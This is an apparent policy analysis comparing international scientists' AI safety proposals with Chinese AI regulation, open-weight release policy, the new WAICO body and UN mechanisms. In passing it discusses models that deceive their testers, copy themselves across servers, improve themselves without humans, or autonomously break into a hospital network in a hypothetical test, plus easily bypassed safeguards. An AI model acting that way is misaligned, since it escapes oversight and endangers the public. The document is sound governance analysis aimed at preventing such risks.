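An earlier draft would have required all providers to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final article covers only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and it no longer mentions timing. Companies should still expect to complete the assessment before launch. In *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, the law firm Zhong Lun calls the assessment a "pivotal step" for a product's market entry.

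The draft would also have required all training data to comply with the state's information controls, which would have set Chinese developers back by months, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. The final version required companies to ensure only that outputs visible to the public complied. A lawyer who has represented Alibaba told the Times that some influential technology companies have successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies. This history is a bad sign for the scientists' plan, because registering training runs would extend regulation back into the stage where officials had just loosened it.

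A company that files must submit an assessment report. TC260 explained how to prepare one in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The company may assess itself or hire an outside firm. The report records whether the company meets each requirement and includes evidence. For any requirement the company doesn't meet, the report gives the reason and the company's plan to comply. If the company has assessed itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal assessments must sign the report.

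The signatures make particular people answerable, similar to the Venice signatories' suggestion that AI engineers should have a personal duty to protect the public. But a company's assessment of its own work is not an independent audit.

Once a service is running, the Interim Measures let regulators inspect it and make the provider explain its training data and algorithms. Regulators can issue warnings and order corrections, and if the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked. The Measures do not give them the power to halt a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous.

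### What the assessment tests

Since November 2025, providers have had a national standard to follow, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, ethnic and gender discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. At least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31. Assessors need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks that concern political content and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the others.

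TC260's 2024 document sets the pass marks for testing. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from the question bank, and at least 900 of every 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The assessor then draws 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 285. To check that the model is not too cautious, the assessor also draws 300 sensitive but legitimate questions, for example about Chinese history or the political system, and the model may refuse no more than 15.

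These pass rates make sense for content moderation, where one bad answer among many does limited harm, but they would be far too lax for dangerous capabilities. A model that refuses 285 of 300 requests for help with a cyberattack has helped 15 times, and an attacker may need only one useful answer. Refusal tests also measure only a model's propensity to refuse, and anyone with a copy of the weights can change that by retraining the model.

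The assessment can partly cover weapons, because an assessor could put questions about bombs under terrorism or national security. But the standard's main requirements do not include practical tests of dangerous capabilities, such as a trial attack on a closed network.

The 2024 document did acknowledge such dangers. TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. But it included no test for these risks, and the main requirements of the 2025 standard contain nothing similar. Officials were probably still worried, since TC260's broader risk framework was becoming more explicit about loss of control at about the same time. They probably see filing as a tool for managing content and use other tools for frontier risks.

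Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the New York Times in early 2026 that California's AI law requires companies to plan for the possibility that a system escapes human control or causes many deaths, while Chinese rules focus more on information control and data protection. The Chinese rules are still demanding. Zhipu AI warned investors of the substantial burden of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations.

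The scientists' general demand for testing before release matches Chinese practice, but their demands for safety cases, independent audits and tests of dangerous capabilities go beyond it. Their demand for registration above a threshold is consistent with the advice in TC260's framework but goes further than the law requires.

### Plans for an AI law

Under Article 20, which legislators added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, the state will support AI research, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. Concordia AI points out that the article belongs to a chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the state will do. The article gives officials a basis for expanding evaluation but does not require companies to submit their models.

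Draft ethics measures, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would cover research that filing does not. Everyone engaged in AI science and technology would have to respect ethical principles, including "ensuring controllability and trustworthiness", throughout their work. This would apply even to a laboratory that never releases anything, but such a principle is much weaker than a duty to report a training run.

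Officials spoke more urgently about legislation as 2026 went on. At the annual parliamentary session in March, the justice minister promised faster research on AI legislation. In July the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said it would speed up work on an AI law itself. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports.

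In the fullest announcement, on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's high-technology department, said that China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. It would also write rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, and set safety standards and ethical norms for AI's whole life cycle. China still had no national AI law then, according to Caixin's report on the announcement, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

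"Life cycle" could be the most important phrase, because a model's life includes its training and its use inside the company. Standards that covered both would close the largest gap between Chinese rules and the scientists' demands. But China Daily had already described version 2.0 of TC260's framework as a shift to "full life cycle governance" (Jiang 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*), and that shift did not bring training runs into the filing system. Standards can also cover data quality and labelling at every stage without requiring tests of whether a model can attack a power grid.

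Some of the people likely to influence the law want more than this. Concordia AI describes an article in *Science* by Chinese legal experts, including the lead drafters of two academic proposals for an AI law, and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek. The article defends China's approach of regulating services while exempting research and open-source releases. But it also recommends "a more cautious approach" to frontier models and urges developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about safety. This is a weak form of the safety case, and it is significant that staff of companies that publish open models endorsed it.

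### The conflict over open-weight models

Chinese policy promotes the open-source release of AI models, which the London signatories most want to delay. An NDRC action plan of July 2026, reprinted in Yicai's *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026), encourages countries to share general-purpose large models and build international open-source communities. The chair's statement from that month's World AI Conference, which Jiemian published, calls open source and openness "vital pathways" for AI development.

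Officials also treat the success of open models as a national achievement. At the end of July, an NDRC spokesman noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had released open models with about a trillion parameters and that global downloads of Chinese models had passed ten billion, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). Because the NDRC counts these downloads as progress, it will not readily accept a rule that delays them.

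The scientists argue for delaying release because nobody can recall published weights. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can verify users' identities, watch for misuse, and restrict access or switch the model off if researchers find a dangerous capability. These measures don't affect copies that other people run. The London signatories add that the safeguards built into current models, especially open-weight ones, are "fragile and routinely bypassed". They expected groups with very few resources to acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, so even a short delay could give hospitals and power companies time to repair their systems.

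Supporters of open models answer that secrecy does not make software safe. Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, which summarises New York Times reporting, attributes to them the argument that more people can look for weaknesses in an open model and develop solutions. Incidents in which American AI systems hacked computer networks have strengthened this view in China, where some people now see open models as a defence against unsafe technology. Another argument for open models is fairness. The NDRC presents them as a foundation on which other countries can innovate locally. Without them, a country that cannot afford to train its own models would depend on foreign companies for access.

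The two sides disagree less than it seems. The defensive argument is a good reason to let many people examine a model, but it isn't a reason to give attackers access on the same day. A hospital's security team benefits most if it sees the model before attackers do, as the signatories propose. The argument from fairness is harder to answer. Somebody must decide who counts as a "validated" defender, and if only large companies and rich countries qualify, a delay would leave everyone else without the model and less prepared for its release. The signatories want particular attention for regions with weak biosecurity, but they offer no comparable assurance about early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities.

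Delaying a release also does little good if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. A Chinese company that waited alone would lose users without making anyone much safer. This is probably why the signatories assign particular responsibility to the United States and China.

For biological risks, the signatories propose a measure that fits Chinese policy much better. Developers would remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data so that they could still publish the weights. TC260 already gives similar advice about sensitive weapons data, though the signatories admit that this measure would not be a lasting solution on its own. Cyberattacks have no equally neat solution, because finding and fixing a flaw takes largely the same skills as exploiting it.

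The demand for delay differs from Chinese practice, but official texts leave some room for it. The NDRC's plan also calls for joint safety guidelines for open source. The chair's statement endorses open-source development "in a responsible manner" and urges leading companies to "ensure the safe deployment of frontier models". Officials could cite either passage to justify a limited delay. But the statement also calls on governments to respect the "independent choices of enterprises", which a company could cite to resist a delay.

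### One model under both systems

Suppose a company in Shanghai trains a model with a trillion parameters. It plans to run a chatbot on the model and publish the weights.

The Chinese filing rules require nothing of a company while it is training a model. TC260's guidance on registration might apply in principle, but it sets no threshold, so the company cannot tell whether the guidance covers its model. Under the Beijing proposal, if governments required registration in advance, the company would register the training run as soon as the planned compute passed a set level. Regulators could then ask for evidence during training. If an early version of the model passed a warning threshold, they could pause the work until independent experts had approved a safety case.

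A company might finish a model and let its own engineers use it for three months. If the model broke into a copy of a hospital network without human help during an internal test, the filing rules would not require the company to report this, because it had not yet offered the model to the public. Under the scientists' regime, the model would already be registered, and the test result would trigger further testing and a delay under the London compact.

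Next the company prepares its chatbot for filing. Of 1,000 sampled answers, 930 are clean, and the model refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse. It passes, although no one has tested whether it can hack the hospital network. If only 880 answers had been clean, it would have failed, even if it could not hack anything. The scientists' regime would have allowed that second, harmless model, because offensive or politically unwelcome answers do not cross any of their red lines.

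The Interim Measures regulate services, and a company that uploads model weights for others to download is not obviously providing one. The legal experts' article in *Science* describes open-source releases as exempt. The company could therefore publish the weights while its chatbot awaited approval. If regulators later suspended the chatbot, the downloaded copies would still work.

Under the London proposal, the company would hold the weights back and give vetted security teams access first. If the teams repaired the flaws that the model used to enter the hospital network, say in eight weeks, the company might then be free to publish the weights, even though the model would be just as capable as before. The signatories accept this because they regard some delays as temporary. But if the model had crossed the Beijing red line on autonomous cyberattacks, as its performance in the hospital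 test suggests, repairing one set of flaws would not be enough. The company would have to keep the weights private or train a weaker model for release.

The scientists' regime could also miss the danger if the evaluators used poor tools and never discovered what the model can do. They would then judge it to be below the threshold, and it would be released on schedule. A criminal group could download it and train it further for attacks. The Ditchley proposal would require the group to register its modified version, but the group would not comply.

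## The international body: oversight in the statements, cooperation in WAICO

Even if a country registers and tests its models and holds back the dangerous ones, it can still be attacked with a model that another country released. At every meeting, the IDAIS scientists have therefore urged governments to coordinate, and at three of the five they asked for new international institutions. Their proposals range from an overseer that could shut countries out of world markets to information-sharing between a few national agencies.

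China has founded its own international AI organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. WAICO shares some aims with the scientists' proposals, but official accounts of it describe no power to audit, inspect or punish anyone.

### Market access as a penalty

At Ditchley in 2023 the scientists called for "coordinated global action", according to IDAIS, but their concrete measures, such as registration and independent audits, were tasks for national regulators. Five months later in Beijing they were far more ambitious and called for "multilateral institutions and agreements" to govern the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the text that IDAIS published, these institutions would have enforcement mechanisms to stop anyone crossing the red lines and to ensure that countries share the benefits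 of AI broadly.

Trade would be the main means of enforcement. Governments would agree on global safety standards, and each country would write them into its own rules. International auditors would then compare those rules with the standards, and only countries that passed would have access to global markets. The auditors would examine governments rather than companies. For example, they would check whether Chinese rules require someone to find out if a model can attack a power grid and to act on the answer, but they would not assess the model themselves.

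Auditing a few dozen governments is easier than auditing thousands of developers, and the international auditors would not necessarily need to see any company's model weights. The design has a precedent in the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that reviews countries' rules against money laundering and lists those that fall short, which makes foreign banks warier of doing business there. Robert Trager, an Oxford political scientist who signed in Beijing, had proposed a similar scheme for AI with colleagues in 2023, in which an international organisation would certify countries and members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries.

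The threat would work best on countries whose companies need foreign customers, because those companies would press their governments to pass the audit. It would do little to restrain a military laboratory that sells nothing abroad. Other countries could shut out a small economy at little cost to themselves, but small economies rarely train the most capable models. The threat is hardest to use against the United States and China, where it matters most, because shutting out either would hurt everyone who trades with it, and both governments know this.

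The signatories did not say who would write the standards or appoint the auditors, or whether the auditors would check that a government applies its rules or only that it has them. A government could pass a strict law and quietly exempt a favoured laboratory. The signatories also did not define "global markets", which could mean trade in AI services alone, in AI services and chips, or in every product designed with AI. A wider definition would strengthen the threat but make any government less likely to agree to it.

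### From Venice to London

In Venice, six months after Beijing, the scientists proposed that each state first set up an authority for AI incidents and that an international body then bring these authorities together. According to IDAIS, the body would help the authorities develop and audit safety regulations and would ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including model registration and disclosure.

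The authorities would also prepare a global contingency plan. If a model copied itself onto servers in five countries, for instance, officials in each would need to know whom to call, who may order a shutdown and what evidence to preserve. Countries can work this out in advance without agreeing on penalties, and even rivals have good reasons to do so.

Over time the body could set standards and use verification to enforce each country's safety assurance system. Loss of market access was again a possible penalty, but the signatories described enforcement as mutual, which suggests that states would impose penalties on one another. The body would then need no coercive powers. However, each state would decide for itself whether to punish a trading partner, and many would find reasons not to.

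National systems could differ, as long as states recognised each other's. A developer whose safety case satisfied the authorities in Singapore would not have to start again in France. This is probably the most attractive part of the Venice plan for companies.

The Venice signatories also acknowledged that much of the necessary technology did not exist. They wanted governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for verification research through global funds, which would grow to a significant fraction of worldwide spending on AI research and development. Money from many countries would protect the researchers' independence. The resulting methods would let a state check a developer's test results without seeing the developer's secrets, and might later let it check another state's declarations of large training runs. The signatories mentioned independent audits, software that records what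 a system did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. A chip could, for example, log how much computing it has done, so that outsiders could compare the total with the owner's declaration.

The Venice signatories meant this body only as a beginning. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime that would prevent anyone from developing models that pose global catastrophic risks, but they did not describe that regime.

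In July 2025, the Shanghai signatories again called for an international body, in a simpler form. It would coordinate standards and verification in support of the red lines, according to IDAIS. The Venice signatories had expected the body to take up verification later, but the Shanghai signatories made it part of the core work. The organisers' summary does not mention market penalties.

In a declaration made in London in April 2026 and reprinted by Tsinghua AIR, the scientists asked "leading AI jurisdictions", particularly the United States and China, to develop their own capacity to evaluate models for cyberattack and biological capabilities. They did not ask for a new body. They also asked these jurisdictions to arrange to share signs of AI-enabled attacks with one another. To help catch criminals, they welcomed cooperation between developers and existing organisations such as Interpol.

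The signatories' strictest international demand was that governments coordinate on mandatory screening of DNA orders as an immediate priority. Some companies make DNA to order, and screening means checking whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. One country's rules are of limited use because a terrorist can order from a supplier in another country.

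### Why the scientists asked for less

The scientists' shift from enforcement to information-sharing could be read as a retreat. It came during years when relations between Washington and Beijing gave them little reason for optimism, and some of them may well have concluded that a powerful international body had become unrealistic.

A better explanation for most of the change is that the London meeting addressed a different problem. The Beijing and Shanghai meetings dealt largely with AI systems that escape human control. A state has to worry that its rivals are building such systems carelessly, so it needs a way to check on them. The London meeting dealt with terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. The American and Chinese governments both want to stop these people, so each can gain from a warning even if it distrusts the sender. The London signatories also expected serious cyberattack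 capabilities to spread within a year, which is too soon to negotiate and staff a new treaty organisation.

The text of the declaration supports this reading. Its signatories call their measures "necessary but not sufficient" and describe the trouble in cybersecurity as a warning about later risks, including loss of control. They did not withdraw any earlier proposal. The change in signatories may also have contributed, although Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed in both Beijing and London.

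Even so, the London plan cannot avoid verification completely. An American company that delays releasing a dangerous model will want to know that its Chinese competitor has done the same, and vice versa. National evaluators could exchange test results, but the declaration leaves open whether either side could check them.

### China's proposals, from principles to an organisation

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the month of the Ditchley meeting. The Initiative is a short list of principles rather than a plan, but Beijing still endorses it, and China (2025) reproduced the text in a contribution to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. In the opening passage, the government describes AI governance as a task for all countries, gives development and security equal weight, and calls on states to reach consensus through dialogue.

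The most important principles for any international overseer concern relations between states. China holds that all countries, whatever their size or political system, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and that companies providing AI abroad should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve. It opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. At the same time, it supports discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. Beijing has thus been open to an institution from the beginning, but hostile to the kind of pressure that would allow one to enforce its rules.

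Premier Li Qiang turned this general support into a proposal on 26 July 2025, when he called for a world AI cooperation organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). The fourth IDAIS meeting had ended in the same city the day before with a call for an international body. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because governments prepare such announcements well in advance.

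The government also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the conference. Most of it concerns development, including infrastructure, data, open source and help for poorer countries. In a section on safety, the government also calls for systems to test and grade risks, sharing of threat information between countries, and emergency response mechanisms. This is fairly close to the cooperation between safety authorities that the scientists had proposed in Venice. The plan does not make states answerable to anyone for carrying it out.

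Officials spent the following year looking for members. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China was stepping up preparations and inviting all parties to join by June 2026, when the government presented a white paper on global governance.

Xi gave his keynote on 17 July 2026, the day after countries signed the founding agreement. He presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South and a way to unite countries behind both developing and governing AI, according to Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said China would provide 5,000 AI training places over five years, aimed at poorer countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

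Xi's keynote covered safety as well as development. Besides his remarks on loss of control, he promised better laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to China Economic Review's summary. But the measures in that summary are domestic. Xi launched WAICO in the same speech, yet officials have not presented it as the means of dealing with loss of control, the danger that most worries the IDAIS scientists.

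### What WAICO can do

China's foreign ministry and Xinhua, the state news agency, give the fullest official descriptions of the agreement. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the ministry's account, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". This aim includes safety, but only in general terms.

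*世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Xinhua, 2026) lists three areas of work for WAICO. The priority is capacity building, through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. WAICO will also match countries that need AI products or skills with those that can supply them, and encourage members to build open-source communities together. Finally, it will support the UN's role in AI governance, including the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

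Any of these could address safety. A training course might teach regulators to test models for dangerous capabilities, and a policy exchange might cover incident reports. But Xinhua mentions neither. It does reassure prospective members that joining will not affect their cooperation with third parties and that WAICO will not place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development.

The word "unnecessary" leaves a little room for a member to argue that a limit on self-replicating AI is necessary. The officials probably did not intend that reading. They were recruiting governments that want more AI, and a promise of light obligations makes membership easier to accept.

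The RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, describes WAICO in more technical terms. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open source among WAICO's main functions. Such standards can be valuable, but they differ from the safety standards the IDAIS scientists want. A common format lets a Kazakh hospital connect a Chinese diagnostic model to its records, while a safety standard would specify what evidence the developer needs before releasing that model.

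The agreement also covers WAICO's organs, decision-making procedure and membership, but Xinhua and the foreign ministry do not explain how these work. They do not say whether members vote or need consensus, or whether a majority could give the organisation new tasks. If decisions require consensus, one member could block any move towards oversight, but a majority rule would let a coalition at least set up a safety committee. Xinhua's emphasis on sovereign equality and consultation makes consensus the more likely practice, whatever the formal rule.

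On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, signed the agreement to establish WAICO. Eight more signed at the end of the month, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, as the state broadcaster CCTV reported in *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify it and would now work to bring the organisation into operation with a focus on the Global South, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). WAICO is therefore still taking shape, and its members could give it more safety work than its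 founders have announced.

The United States is not a member of WAICO, so the organisation cannot check most of the world's leading AI developers. It could still help spread safety rules among countries that use AI but do not build the most powerful models. That would be useful, but it was not the main purpose of the body the scientists proposed.

### China's support for the UN panel and Dialogue

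WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. This is slightly at odds with China's support since 2023 for creating an AI institution through UN discussions. Chinese officials present WAICO as a complement to the UN, and China has also backed two new UN mechanisms.

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects. The dialogue gives governments a place to discuss policy, and the panel reports to it each year. The dialogue's first two sessions were planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, according to Xinhua's *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (2025).

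China had supported both ideas in its Action Plan a month earlier. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq's representative spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries with which Beijing often aligns itself, and called for fair access to AI and for governance based on sovereignty, fairness and transparency. The statement is good evidence of the coalition's priorities, but because it was made for well over a hundred countries, it does not show exactly what the Chinese government wanted.

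In Venice, the IDAIS scientists wrote that states needed more scientific consensus on risks and red lines before a safety system could work. The panel's forty experts, who come from many countries, can contribute to that consensus, and governments that distrust American or Chinese laboratories may trust a UN report more. But the panel assesses published evidence and does not enter laboratories to collect it, so a company that hides a dangerous test result from its own government can hide it from the panel just as easily.

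### The functions compared

The table compares what the scientists requested with the publicly described functions of WAICO and the two UN mechanisms. The last column shows how those requests relate to Chinese policy as a whole.

| Function | IDAIS statements | WAICO | UN panel and Dialogue | Relation to Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convening | Regular meetings of national AI safety authorities | Exchanges on policy and technology | Dialogue open to UN members | Tracks |
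| Standards | Common safety requirements, later enforceable | Technical standards and interoperability | Scientific assessments that could inform standards | Exceeds |
| Incident reporting | Shared reporting and contingency plans | None announced | None announced | Tracks the 2025 Action Plan in outline |
| Audit | Auditors check national rules (Beijing); independent auditors check developers (Venice) | None announced | None announced | Exceeds |
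| Inspection | Research into ways for states to check one another; no explicit right to enter laboratories | None announced | None announced | Exceeds |
| Penalties | Loss of market access | None announced; promise of no "unnecessary" constraints | None announced | Exceeds, and comes close to diverging |
| Sharing of benefits | Broad access to AI's benefits | First priority | Narrowing the digital divide | Tracks |

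The scientists and the government agree on most forms of cooperation that leave each state free to ignore the result, but they disagree about letting outsiders judge a state's conduct. Incident reporting falls between the two. A government gives up very little by sharing a warning about a criminal group, but reporting a dangerous failure in its own leading laboratory exposes it to blame and perhaps to foreign pressure. The Action Plan supports sharing information about threats but does not clearly commit China to reporting dangerous failures in its own laboratories.

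Official policy on sharing AI's benefits is more detailed than the scientists' demands. The Beijing signatories wanted the world to share them but did not explain how. China has offered training places and an organisation to coordinate them. Critics can reasonably point out that these programmes also win China influence and customers, though that may not matter to a country that needs trained engineers.

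### Sovereignty and outside judgement

An international audit of Chinese AI rules would be sensitive even if the auditors cared only about catastrophic risks. China also uses its main procedure for testing chatbots to control political content, so an auditor who asked how regulators test models would quickly come across censorship. Negotiators could limit the audit to dangerous capabilities, but given China's repeated emphasis on non-interference, its officials might still fear that foreign governments would use the audit to criticise the political system.

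Market penalties raise a further problem. Washington already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Beijing regards such measures as an attempt to hold back its development. A rule that cuts countries off from markets for failing a safety test could look to Beijing like another such attempt, especially if Western experts wrote most of the test.

There are two good replies to this objection. First, China's Initiative objects to unilateral coercion, while the scientists propose a multilateral system in which China would help write the standards and the United States would face the same audit. Second, the system could benefit Chinese companies. Foreign governments can now exclude a Chinese model on vague security grounds, but under the Beijing proposal a country that passed the audit would have a strong claim to access. That claim would be weaker if governments kept their own security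 exceptions, as they probably would, since they do so in existing trade agreements.

A sovereign state can also accept outside checks by treaty. China belongs to the World Trade Organization, which can authorise members to retaliate against a country that breaks the rules, and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit declared sites. In both cases Beijing accepted limits in return for something it valued and for similar limits on others. The demands for audits and penalties therefore go beyond China's current AI policy but are not flatly incompatible with it, though an audit that other powers imposed without China's consent would be.

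The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best-known model for such an exchange, and Guterres said in 2023 that he favoured the idea of an AI agency inspired by it. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully, and its inspectors check that they do not divert material to weapons. The Beijing signatories called for a similar combination of measures against the spread of the most dangerous AI technologies and broad access to the benefits, and they cited Cold War cooperation as a precedent. WAICO offers assistance but no inspections. The comparison with nuclear technology has limits. Inspectors can measure uranium, which is scarce and hard to produce, but a thief can copy a model's weights in hours. The nuclear system also places its strictest duties on countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the strongest powers first, since they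 train the most capable models. Even the IAEA cannot punish a country by itself and has to report violations to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States have vetoes.

The United States is also an obstacle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The American objection is in some ways broader than the Chinese one, because Washington opposed global governance itself, while China wants international institutions that respect sovereignty and give developing countries a larger voice. But neither government has offered to let an international body judge its AI companies or its laws, and the IDAIS scientists consider those powers the most important.

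Rivalry makes this harder to change. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who has analysed WAICO, compares the two countries' competition over AI to the Cold War antagonism between Washington and Moscow. A government that fears losing such a race will suspect that any audit is designed to slow it down. The Venice signatories saw this problem and asked states to cooperate on AI safety separately from their competition over capabilities. The request is sensible but difficult to carry out, because the same test that reveals a dangerous cyber capability also shows a rival how advanced a model is.

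### Inclusion and the smaller club

The scientists and the Chinese government both want poorer countries to gain from AI and to have a say in how the world governs it. The Beijing signatories wanted international institutions to govern AI "safely and inclusively", and WAICO's founders have made capacity building their first priority. But the government treats inclusion mainly as a matter of equal rights and access, while the scientists also see it as part of a bargain in which countries accept safety rules in return for benefits.

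The London proposal puts some strain on this agreement, because arrangements among "leading AI jurisdictions" would start with a small group. A small group has practical advantages, since a handful of countries host most of the important developers and can share sensitive information more easily than 190 governments can. Yet China has opposed exclusive groups since 2023, and WAICO's members might resent rules already settled by the United States and China. Beijing could defend its own participation by arguing that the group does not stop anyone else from developing AI. This argument would be less convincing if the group also decided which open-weight models the rest of the world may download, and when.

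The scientists' market-access plan would be hardest on the same countries. A government with no AI specialists could fail an international audit because it had nobody to write the rules, even if no company on its territory trains powerful models. The Beijing signatories did not propose an exemption or a grace period. WAICO could help by training regulators and providing model laws, so that poorer members could meet common safety standards without losing access to markets. Its founders would have to add safety evaluation to the curriculum, which they could do without giving the organisation any power over its members.

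## Why Yao, Zhang and Xue signed

Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan have endorsed international audits and trade penalties that no official Chinese text proposes. The best evidence of their reasons is what they have said elsewhere and the other international statements they joined. Their concerns differ somewhat because Yao is a theorist, Zhang used to run a large company, and Xue studies how governments make rules.

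### Yao: systems without guarantees

Yao became known for his work in the theory of computation, where researchers can prove, for example, that a sorting program puts every possible list in the right order. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about how a large AI model will behave. In an interview reported in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025), Yao gave this lack of theoretical guarantees as a reason AI safety matters so much. He also thought that artificial general intelligence was arriving faster than people had expected.

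A month earlier, in June 2025, he had been blunter. He warned that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people", and called for attention to "existential risks". MIRI takes both remarks from a *South China Morning Post* report.

The two worries are connected because, without proof, regulators depend on tests that a deceptive model could fool. Yao signed the Shanghai statement on deceptive AI a month after this warning, so it matched what he was already saying in public.

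He has been less specific about institutions. According to CHAI, he stressed at Ditchley the need to "work together as a global community", a goal almost anyone could endorse. He was also more cautious in the July interview, where he cited "several experts" for the view that people may struggle to control an AI smarter than themselves. He added that people everywhere could live better if safety governance worked well. He seems to regard the danger as serious but manageable.

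### Zhang: safety as engineering and investment

Zhang was the first of the three to sign an international warning. In May 2023, five months before Ditchley, he joined the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. In its single sentence, the signatories call for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Yao and Xue were not on the published list of signatories as of October 2024.

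Zhang's remarks are mostly practical. At Ditchley he wanted governments and companies to "invest heavily in frontier AI safety research and engineering". The statement he signed there said that leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that government agencies should fund independent safety and governance research in at least the same proportion.

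A company that kept the promise alone would have less money for products than a rival that ignored it, so executives have good reason to want a rule that applies to everyone, including foreign competitors. As a former president of Baidu, Zhang would know this. He may not have reasoned this way, but it would explain why he supports international coordination.

The London declaration, as Tsinghua AIR reprinted it, also contains a commercial argument. The signatories point out that the Chernobyl disaster still hurts nuclear power, although modern reactors are much safer. An AI catastrophe could likewise destroy public trust and waste the technology's benefits. On this view, safety rules protect the industry from its most careless members. Zhang made this argument jointly with the other signatories, so it is not clear how much of it is his.

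He is also the most openly interested in whether the dialogues have any effect. After the Venice meeting, he called the dialogues' statements a "critical and credible source of references" for governments drafting policy, including China's, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. He did not name a policy they had changed.

### Xue: institutions that cannot keep up

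Yao and Zhang start from the technology, while Xue starts from the slowness of government. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a long interview with Xue at the end of July 2026, which Pekingnology (2026) translated. He divided the risks into misuse, loss of control and the effects of AI on society as a whole. He called loss of control "the most concerning" and thought that it and misuse had already begun to emerge.

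Xue said that humanity must retain ultimate control over AI systems. He was particularly worried that a model might keep improving itself without human engineers, because nobody would know how capable it could become. He called this "a stage that must be avoided", which is close to the first red line he signed in Beijing. He also said that more people in the industry were asking whether to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he described the danger of self-improvement but did not say yes or no.

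Xue spoke in more detail about institutions at a public discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders held in Washington at the end of April 2026. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript. Xue called the many international efforts on AI "fragmented" and less effective than they should be, and blamed uncertainty about the risks, the speed of technical change and the rivalry between the leading countries.

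He proposed that China and the United States find "safe zones", subjects on which they could cooperate despite that rivalry. His examples, as listed by Tsinghua I-AIIG, include recognising each other's safety standards and jointly monitoring risks. Such cooperation could begin without a treaty. For instance, two laboratories might agree on how to test whether a model can copy itself, and each could then understand the other's results.

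He has long favored this gradual approach. He and Zhao Jing published a paper on "agile governance" of new industries in 2019, and he explained the idea again in Washington. Under agile governance, regulators should act early and fix gaps in their rules later, and work with companies instead of playing cat and mouse with them. They should also avoid heavy punishment where it may not work, unless there is a clear danger to the public interest.

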